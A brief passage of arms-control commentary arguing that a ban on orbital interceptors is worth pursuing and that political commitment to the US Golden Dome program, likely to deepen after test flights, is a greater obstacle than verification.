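A ban on orbital interceptors would be among the most useful agreements, and verifying it is a smaller obstacle than the US government's commitment to Golden Dome. That commitment will probably grow after the first test flights, because ending the program would then mean giving up working hardware and hurting the companies that build it.
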